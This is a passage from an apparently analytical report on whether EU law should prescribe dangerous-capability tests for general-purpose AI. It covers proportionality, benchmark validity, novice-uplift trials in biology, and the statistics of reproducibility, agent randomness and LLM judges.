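- Suitability: the evaluation must provide a minimum amount of information about the risk. To do so it should be realistic, specific to that risk, rigorous, and sensitive enough to register changes in the model's ability.
- Necessity: no other evaluation may provide at least as much information with less burden. Burden includes money, computing and staff time, and also intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.
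- Balancing: the burden must not clearly outweigh the information. This depends partly on how dangerous the model appears to be and on the size of the developer.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the steps with a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each point is one possible evaluation, and each testing method forms a curve because evaluators can make a test larger or more elaborate. An evaluation passes the necessity step if no other evaluation is at least as effective with less burden. Such evaluations lie on the Pareto frontier, the outer edge of all the curves.

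Two invented tests show how this works. Both measure whether a model could help hackers. PlantedBugs shows the model a passage of code with a deliberate flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw. It costs €10,000 to set up and €40 per task. OpenHunt gives the model a whole program and no hints. It costs €100,000 to set up and €10,000 per task. Each test also has an invented information score out of 100, and an evaluation needs at least 30 points to be suitable.

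| Invented evaluation | Cost | Information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlantedBugs, 100 tasks | €14,000 | 20 | Unsuitable, because it scores below 30 |
| PlantedBugs, 1,000 tasks | €50,000 | 40 | Suitable and necessary |
| PlantedBugs, 10,000 tasks | €410,000 | 45 | Unnecessary, because ten OpenHunt tasks provide as much for about half the cost |
| OpenHunt, 10 tasks | €200,000 | 45 | Suitable and necessary |
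| OpenHunt, 50 tasks | €600,000 | 75 | Suitable and necessary |
| OpenHunt, 500 tasks | €5,100,000 | 80 | Suitable and necessary, but probably out of balance |

Moving from 1,000 PlantedBugs tasks to 50 OpenHunt tasks adds 35 points for €550,000, or about €16,000 a point. Increasing the OpenHunt tasks from 50 to 500 adds 5 points for €4.5 million, or €900,000 a point. A regulator could hardly justify requiring the second step unless the model looked exceptionally dangerous.

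Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and continuing only if the results are inconclusive or worrying. In the invented example, the developer would run 1,000 PlantedBugs tasks on every model and 50 OpenHunt tasks only on models that did well. If seven models in ten clearly failed the first test, the average cost per model would be €50,000 + 0.3 × €600,000 = €230,000, compared with €600,000 for running OpenHunt on every model. Skipping OpenHunt is safe only if a model that fails the easier test would also fail the harder one, and if the developer has drawn out the model's full ability.

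The paper applies the same steps to three real cybersecurity tests. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the vulnerable code, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive. Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method includes some evaluations that pass the necessity step, but they don't assign information scores.

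Nobody yet knows how to assign the scores in that column of the table. An evaluation may be informative about one aspect of a risk but poor on another, and according to the paper, comparing two evaluations requires value judgements as well as data. The scores matter legally. If the 50 OpenHunt tasks were worth 45 points rather than 75, the ten-task version would make them unnecessary, and a developer could challenge a demand to run all 50. EU courts give regulators some discretion in complex technical assessments, but officials can't say whether a test is worth its cost without some idea of how relevant its results are.

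The burden of compliance is also uncertain. Marino and Lane cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, or as much as €400,000 for some types. These figures are for AI systems, not the most capable models, whose developers could easily afford €400,000. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that researchers should seek consensus on what state-of-the-art evaluations cost and on which ones to trust.

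### The argument against fixing the method now

The main argument against prescribing tests starts from relevance. It has four premises:

1. A detailed duty is justified only if the act it names reveals or reduces the risk.
2. Knowing this takes a measure that is valid, repeatable and able to detect the worst case.
3. For the main risks of general-purpose AI, experts have not agreed on such a measure.
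4. Fixing an inadequate measure in law does more harm than leaving the method open.

Therefore, lawmakers should not fix the method yet.

A measure is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. The worst case is the most harmful thing the model could do when used by a skilled person. Most people who make this argument defend only part of it, and some reject the conclusion.

Guha and colleagues come closest to premise 1 when they ask whether compliance would have a reasonable chance of materially reducing the harm at a feasible cost. The premise is about what justifies a law, so no experiment could refute it outright. But evidence could weaken it by showing that detailed duties were worthwhile for another reason, such as producing records that later helped researchers develop better tests.

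Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, accept much of premise 2. They write that standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results. AI upsets this assumption because the same model can give different answers to the same input. They still want European standards. They think a test should count as reproducible if the measured properties stay within set limits from run to run, even when the outputs differ. General standards would prescribe the process and the records, and standards for particular sectors, such as medicine, would add the pass marks. This works better for finished products than for general-purpose models, which don't belong to a sector and would still need somebody to set their pass marks, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

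Cases where regulators prescribed a test without validating it, and the test missed the danger, would support premise 2. But the premise is too broad if it covers every kind of duty. Guha and colleagues recommend that developers report incidents, because this would help officials learn about emerging risks and require little technical capacity. American regulators of aviation, medicines and consumer products already run incident-reporting schemes. An incident report can reveal a risk without a validated test, so the premise is more plausible for duties to test than for detailed duties in general.

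On premise 3, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* raises the question of what "state of the art" means in Article 55 and reports that no biosecurity evaluation had consensus support in 2025. *Measurement Without Validity* is somewhat more positive about evaluations of AI agents. It says they provide a "directional signal", but that researchers overstate how valid and precise they are. Mougan and colleagues still consider it an open problem how much information makes an evaluation suitable.

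The premise would be better supported if competent laboratories tested the same model and reached conflicting verdicts, or if test scores failed to predict what people could do with the model. It could also be false for only some risks. If several laboratories could replicate the results of a test of biological knowledge, and those results matched controlled trials with novices, the premise would be false for biological risk even if nobody could measure loss of control. A survey of experts wouldn't be enough to settle the question, because agreement or disagreement among experts doesn't establish whether a test works.

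El Filali and Bedar hold a version of premise 4, since they expect any fixed method to become obsolete quickly. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical research that AI governance needs, had already warned, citing Guha and colleagues, that gaps in tools and expertise could make regulation counterproductive. Khutsishvili (2025) argues similarly in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that the Act defines unsettled categories as if they were scientifically established, which gives regulators false confidence and could tie Europe to an outdated framework. But Khutsishvili's proposed remedy is regular revision, which lawmakers could also apply to a detailed testing rule.

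Guha and colleagues support premise 4 only in part. They advise against rushing into heavy regulation and observe that more specific rules expose more conflicts between goals. But they warn that if legislators enact only general principles, companies and officials will have to resolve those conflicts, and companies that regulate themselves have poor incentives to resolve them well.

Premise 4 compares two harms, so evidence about only one of them can't settle it. The premise would be more convincing if developers kept running a compulsory test long after it had stopped distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones, or gave up better tests to pay for it. It would be less convincing if developers who were free to choose picked tests that their models were almost certain to pass. The AI Office may already have some evidence about such choices in the answers to the information requests it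 sent in August 2026.

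## Whether a test measures the risk named in the law

Laws that require developers to test AI models name risks, such as a biological attack, but the tests produce scores. Someone has to show that a test's score reflects the risk before a regulator can act on the score or lawmakers can write the test into law.

The technical term for this is construct validity, an idea from psychology, where researchers test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to AI benchmarks, which they divide into three parts: the phenomenon researchers want to know about, the task the model has to do, and the metric they use to score it. For GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer school-level word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer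 exactly matches the correct one. A model's score may not reflect how well it reasons, since it may do well because it saw the questions during training, or badly only because it misread the English.

Psychologists have developed several narrower checks. A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. Researchers also check whether its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same thing, and not with scores on tests of something else.

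Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice also calls for external validity, which means that results hold outside the test. A test's validity depends on what people want to conclude from it. For example, a driving theory test measures knowledge of traffic rules quite well, but a pass doesn't show that someone can drive.

### From a score to a legal finding

If a model outscores most virologists on a benchmark, an official needs at least six inferences to move from that score to a finding that "this model materially raises the risk of a biological attack".

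| Inference | What could break it |
|---|---|
| The model can answer these questions. | The answers leaked into its training data, the scoring program made mistakes, or the model was lucky. |
| It can answer questions of this kind in general. | The questions cover only what was easy to collect or easy to mark. |
| It would give a novice correct and usable help. | Novices ask vaguer questions than the experts who write benchmarks and can't recognise a wrong answer. Safeguards may also block the request. |
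| With that help, the novice could do the laboratory work. | The work takes manual skill and judgement that text doesn't convey. |
| The novice could carry out an attack from start to finish. | An attacker also has to obtain materials and a laboratory, and then produce, test and release the agent. |
| Attacks therefore become materially more likely. | Few people may want to try, those who do might succeed without this model, and nobody has agreed how large a "material" increase is. |

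*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* describes a similar "risk chain" from a person's intention to the release of a pathogen. Some barriers along the chain are gaps in knowledge, while others are physical, such as controls on hazardous materials. The paper suggests that AI may lower the knowledge barriers while the physical ones probably remain. If so, a knowledge benchmark would reveal little about the stages where materials and equipment are the main obstacle.

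### How well researchers build benchmarks

The inferences at the top of the table depend on the quality of the benchmark. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model screened out most of those. A team of 29 experts then read the remainder and kept 445 papers, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They found that:

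- 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others can't easily tell a real difference between models from chance;
- 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part;
- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested;
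- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
- 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Convenience sampling can distort results in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model that does well on AIME may still struggle with larger numbers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new set of 100 tasks in November 2026, describes a similar weakness in earlier biology benchmarks. They used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results.

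Contested definitions are a particular problem for lawmakers. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as a typical example. A developer that has to test for harmful manipulation must first decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A biological attack is much easier to define, so the difficulty there is in the later inferences.

The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which may include some of the tests that developers use for dangerous abilities. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the general finding that nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

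Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test questions leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyse the errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They also provide a checklist, and benchmark authors who skip an item should explain why. A law could require AI developers to complete such a checklist for every test they rely on, while still letting them choose the tests.

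The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reached similar conclusions in *AI benchmarking* (2025), which summarises a review of about 110 studies. The review identified nine reasons for caution. Many benchmarks do not measure what their creators say they measure, and some creators never clearly define what they are trying to measure. Companies use benchmarks to advertise their models, which discourages them from looking for flaws. New benchmarks also appear too slowly to keep up with the models. The review's conditions for relying on a benchmark include clear documentation, tasks that reflect real-world abilities, protection against gaming and regular updates. Making a benchmark compulsory would go further than the Centre's conclusion, which is that policymakers should help to work out which benchmarks deserve trust.

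Replacing old benchmarks with new ones helps only to a degree. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models scored too closely to be distinguished well. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old.

AI models can seem strong or weak at biology depending on which skill is tested. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) instead tested whether AI agents could choose the next step in laboratory work. It used 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and gave the agents the information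 available at the time. The best agent, which used the much newer GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria on average. Since the criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. Even so, general ability in biology is evidently too broad a property for a law to test.

### Trials with novices

The best evidence on the middle of the chain comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants were 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone, with objectives but no instructions. All of them could use the internet, and half could also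 use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids, and producing a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Together they imitate the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. In the cell task alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and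 estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Because so few participants succeeded, the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. An official could therefore cite it against a claim that mid-2025 models made novices many times more successful, but not as proof that the models made no difference.

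Most experts had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known: virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%, although there were only 17 of them. Benchmark scores were no better a guide, since o3 had outscored nearly all the specialists but was among the models that produced no clear benefit in the laboratory.

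AI helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The sample was small, and ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice questions. But the confidence interval lies well above 1, unlike the laboratory interval.

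The models working alone often outscored the novices they were helping, so the novices did not make full use of the models' ability. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. In their study, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image of their work to the model, and those who used AI more did no better in the cell task.

The manual skill that laboratory work takes explains only part of the gap between the two studies. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a new analysis of the trial's records by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND. To assemble the plasmids, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and 12 of them had gone on to succeed, a success rate of 21% at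 the laboratory bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, which puts the success rate at the bench at 41%. The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the others might not have done as well with the right pieces and method.

The models had often given wrong advice, so the failure came at an earlier step than it seemed. This affects how long the trial's result stays relevant, because better models can give better advice even though they can't improve people's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

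In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people overestimate how much protection inexperience provides. They say a novice can learn basic techniques in weeks, even without supervision, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants who had only the internet grew the cells, which the organisers had expected to be much harder for beginners. But very few people in the trial completed all three core tasks.

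Neither study covers the whole path to an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. There is little evidence except expert judgement on whether more capable novices would lead to more attacks. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's result. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled their original estimate of the risk. Whether this is a "material" increase is a legal and political question.

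### Testing a model apart from its use

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues against testing general-purpose models apart from their use by comparing them with AI built for a single task. If an AI system predicts which borrowers will default, an evaluator can compare its predictions with what borrowers did, test it on the kind of application it will receive, and expect another evaluator to get the same result. A general-purpose model has no such defined task, and its benchmarks measure broad abilities, such as reasoning, that are often only weakly connected to any real task. Other companies then adapt the model through further training and instructions, which can change its behaviour unpredictably.

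The paper calls this a "framing trap", the mistake of examining a technology without the people and institutions around it. Its example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. The paper argues that such an assessment ignores how people use the model and how organisations build it into their work, so it may miss the source of the harm.

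Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, find the same difficulty in policing, where one model might summarise a witness statement or help to decide which calls are urgent. There is no agreed standard for a good answer across such tasks, so a test has no defined quality to measure. They cite research that found that even in programming, where software can check the result automatically, code that passed the checks was often still unfit for use.

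But Relins and Birks also provide the start of a reply. They treat the model as the right thing to study because its tendencies carry over into every product built on it. Dangerous knowledge carries over too. If a model contains knowledge of how to troubleshoot experiments with viruses, so do the customer-service chatbot and the homework assistant built on it, and an attacker can look for the product with the weakest safeguards. Testing each product separately would mean testing the same knowledge thousands of times.

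*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* is consistent with this reply. It accepts rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, if regulating uses is impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. It discusses biological weapons and loss of control over AI as catastrophic harms, for which acting after the event may be too late.

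The trials suggest that each side is partly right. The models Zhang and colleagues tested did well without help, so testing a model alone can detect the ability. Hong and colleagues' participants could not turn that ability into finished work, so the same test is a poor measure of what novices could do in 2025. The test may still give early warning, since users will gain experience and AI agents may need less help from them.

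A law could ask developers for a narrower finding, such as that a model answers more virology questions correctly than most specialists. That finding requires only the first two inferences in the table. A regulator could combine it with information that developers don't have, such as how well suppliers control dangerous materials. Article 55 instead makes developers assess the systemic risk itself, which requires every inference in the table.

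### What an imperfect test is worth

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim accepts most criticisms of AI evaluations but objects to abandoning the evaluations. Manheim thinks it is a mistake either to trust them or to ignore them. Policymakers who ignore them do not get better evidence, and often decide with none.

How much a result tells an official depends on how often it would have occurred anyway. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would greatly help novices in the laboratory. Suppose also that 95% of models that would help beat experts on a benchmark, but so do 70% of models that wouldn't. If the new model beats the experts, the probability that it would help novices becomes

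(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70) ≈ 25%.

If it does worse than the experts, the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30) = 4%.

With these invented figures, a high score hardly changes the official's mind, while a low score is quite reassuring if the developer has drawn out the model's full ability. According to METR, real biology benchmarks similarly helped companies rule out danger while models did worse than experts, but they can no longer do this alone now that models beat experts on most of them.

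According to Manheim, an evaluation is useful only if readers know exactly what the evaluators did, readers have enough context to interpret the result, and somebody acts differently because of it. The law can readily require developers to report what was done, and it can prompt action by attaching a consequence to a result. Context is harder to legislate because it includes whether the test is valid. Manheim's argument therefore strongly supports requiring evaluations, but gives weaker support for naming a particular benchmark in law.

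METR proposes that researchers run trials with people about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still predict anything, while developers continue to run the benchmarks on each new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which a large developer could easily afford, but four new frontier models came out during the trial, so running one before every release would be impractical. The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but a developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download can't withdraw them.

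## Whether two testers get the same result

A legal pass mark is fair only if a developer and an inspector who run the same test get nearly the same score. The Code of Practice calls for this reproducibility. Part of any difference is due to chance, because the testers may draw different questions and the model may answer the same question differently each time. The rest comes from the prompt, the software around the model, the marking method, and whether the model saw the questions during training.

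### How many questions a pass mark needs

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share *p* of all possible questions on a subject, and a tester draws *n* of them at random. The score varies from draw to draw, with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. For a model whose true share is 50%, that margin is about 10 percentage points either way on 100 questions and about 3 on 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

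Suppose a law bans the release of any model that answers more than 50% of the questions correctly on a test of dangerous biology. The table gives the chance that a model whose true share of correct answers is above the limit would still score low enough to be released.

| True share | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 46% | 27% | 2% |
| 53% | 31% | 3% | practically 0 |
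| 55% | 18% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

A harmless model can also fail by chance. A model with a true score of 49% would exceed a 50% limit 38% of the time on a 100-question test and 25% of the time on a 1,000-question test.

Lawmakers can decide who bears the risk of these mistakes. If the developer has to show that its model is below the 50% limit, the whole margin of error must be below 50%, so the model can score at most 40% on 100 questions, or about 47% on 1,000. If the regulator has to show that the model is above the limit, a developer could release a model that scored 59% on 100 questions.

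The law must also state how many tries count. The model at 53% has a 31% chance of passing a test of 100 questions. If its developer could try five times with new questions each time, the chance of at least one pass would be 84%. Bean and colleagues found in their review that published scores often come without a margin of error.

These calculations treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool, which isn't always what a tester wants. The American standards agency NIST published a guide to benchmark statistics, NIST AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* explains that the guide separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The formula above gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy, so two models may differ significantly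 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

This distinction matters for legislation such as the imaginary VirusLab rule, which sets a limit of 60% on 500 fixed questions. Every inspector would use the same questions, so compliance would not depend on which ones were drawn. But the law is about knowledge of viruses in general, and a score of 60% estimates that knowledge with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Asking each question ten times would reduce the margin only a little, because the answers would still cover only 500 questions.

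NIST's guide also demonstrates a statistical technique, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. In an analysis of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than current methods. But it requires more assumptions about the questions, and a developer that narrowly failed would have strong reason to challenge them.

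### Comparing one model with another

A regulator may want to know whether a new model is more capable than one already on the market, rather than whether it exceeds a fixed number. This usually takes far more questions. If each model gets its own set, the number of questions per model is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *d* is the true difference between the models. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two models near 50% that differ by 2 points, the result is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0004 = 9,800 questions each.

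Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because a hard question is then hard for both. The number is about 7.84 × *q* / *d*², where *q* is the share of questions that exactly one model answers correctly. A tester needs about 3,900 questions if the models get different results on 20% of them, and about 2,000 if they differ on 10%. If the models' results were unrelated, they would differ on half the questions, and the tester would again need about 9,800.

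Pairing works for a duty such as "retest if the new version is clearly more capable than the old one", but not for a fixed pass mark, which involves no second model to compare.

### Randomness in the model

A language model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero makes the model choose the most probable piece every time, but the answers can still vary, for example because of how the company's servers group requests together. Agents work through a task in many steps, so their results have more chances to differ.

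Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the software-bug benchmark. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of such runs in which detecting a 2-point improvement took about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

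The latest agents' scores still vary from run to run. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents optimise whole programs, ran eight of them on the same tasks three times. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. Hy4-Preview, the best agent, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, so it would have been under a legal limit of 35% twice and over it once. The ranking was steadier than the scores, with the top two agents and the bottom one keeping their places in every round.

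An agent's overall score can also stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five runs, yet the agent passed some runs and failed others in 16 of the 32 scenarios. Similarly, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent built on the model Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five.

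The results in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, were much more stable. An agent using the model Astra fully completed 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and never fully completed six others. One likely reason is that most of the tasks were well within its ability, since results vary little when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. *AgentLens*, by contrast, used a model of middling ability to expose the variation. Scores are least stable when models are beginning to cross a legal limit, which is when the limit is most needed.

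Repeating a test reduces only the variation between runs. For the Sonnet agent, differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance and differences between runs for the other 22%. On those figures, running the 87 tasks five times instead of once would cut the standard error from about 4.6 points to 4.2. The tester would need more tasks to get it much lower.

A rule also has to specify how repeated attempts combine into one result. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, its average score for the task is 30%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, while its chance of succeeding every time is practically zero. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, suits a test of what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. A hospital that wanted a dependable assistant would care more about the chance of success every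 time. A requirement that a model "must score below 50%" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure applies.

### When national institutes ran the same tests

Little of the disagreement in the most direct comparison between official testers was due to chance. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their results on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, differed by more than 5 points. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long it let the model reason before cutting it off. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the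 British 94.8%.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, the institutes deliberately wrote their own prompts.

| Institute | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed instructions, no examples, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The British and American institutes reported margins of error of less than half a point, although their scores were more than 9 points apart. The margins accounted for random variation but not for the choice of prompt. If a law had set a limit of 80, the same model would have exceeded it in one country and complied in the other two.

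Prompts used to affect results even more. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changes in formatting alone could shift an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is now out of date, but El Filali and Bedar warn that a model trained to expect one conversation format may still fail badly when a tester uses another.

The network's third exercise tested agents. In the cybersecurity part, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two unnamed open models on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 tasks. With so few tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of more than 15 percentage points on Cybench and about 11 on Intercode. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that after agreeing on a baseline, each institute changed different settings. The exercise is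 therefore better evidence about how settings affect results than about differences between institutes.

Most settings mattered less than the participants had expected:

- Changes to the prompt had no significant effect across the whole analysis, although on Intercode alone they lowered one model's average from 67.5% to 62.0% and the other's from 56.5% to 50.8%.
- Taking away one of the agents' main tools had no significant effect either, because the agents usually found a way round it.
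- Doubling the amount of text that the agents could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.
- Raising the temperature clearly harmed one model but not the other. The full report and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the British institute, disagree about which model it was.

The uncertainty in the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts per task, so running ten added little information. Depending on the model, 49% to 57% of the Intercode tasks had both successes and failures among the ten attempts.

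Faults in the test itself were harder to dismiss. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search of the logs found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A stronger agent could probably have worked around many of these, but the scores may still understate what the models could do.

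If a text-extraction script can make three expert teams' scores differ by several points, a law that specifies only the benchmark and the pass mark leaves out much of what determines the score. To make results repeatable, the law would also have to specify the code version, the limits on length and time, and the exact model version. Hosting companies may serve the same model with different capabilities, for example because some have compressed it to run more cheaply.

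### Who marks the answers

Software can easily mark a multiple-choice test. To judge whether a long answer is harmful, testers often use another language model as the judge.

The network's second exercise compared such a judge with human reviewers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on harmful requests in ten languages. The judge disagreed with the reviewers on more than 5% of the answers in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, a warning at the start of an answer misled the judge, though the answer went on to give harmful information.

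Agents were harder to judge. In the third exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two judge models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average. In most languages the models were more lenient than people, though they were stricter in Mandarin.

A judge's disagreement rate with human reviewers isn't enough to work out how far off its score is, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose human reviewers consider 40% of an agent's actions safe, and a judge disagrees with them on 23% of all actions. If the judge's mistakes fall equally in both directions, it will also report 40%. If every mistake is lenient, it will report 63%. Adding more questions reduces the random error in the score but doesn't correct this bias.

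Human reviewers can be inconsistent too. Vij and colleagues found that some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and in the third exercise reviewers disagreed about what counted as harm. A law could make scores easier to repeat by naming one judge model and one set of marking criteria, but every developer's score would then contain the same bias. Regular checks against human judgements would at least show how large that bias is.

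### Leaked questions

A model can recall leaked answers that it couldn't have worked out. A model that would otherwise score 45% but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions will score 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 45 = 50.5%. Under the law with the 50% limit, its developer couldn't release it.

Two testers using the same questions would both get 50.5%, so rerunning the test can't reveal the leakage. A tester using new questions of equal difficulty would get 45%. Leakage therefore distorts comparisons between models most, since one model may have been trained on the questions and another not.

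Keeping test questions secret reduces the risk that a model has been trained on them. NIST's evaluation programme, AITE, scores models with the same metrics and keeps the test data out of training. It is starting with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a developer can't rerun a secret test to check a result it disputes. A regulator could instead give the questions to an independent laboratory, or publish each set after using it and write a new one. If it wrote a new set, it would have to show that the new questions were as hard as the old ones.

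### One prompt for every model, or one for each

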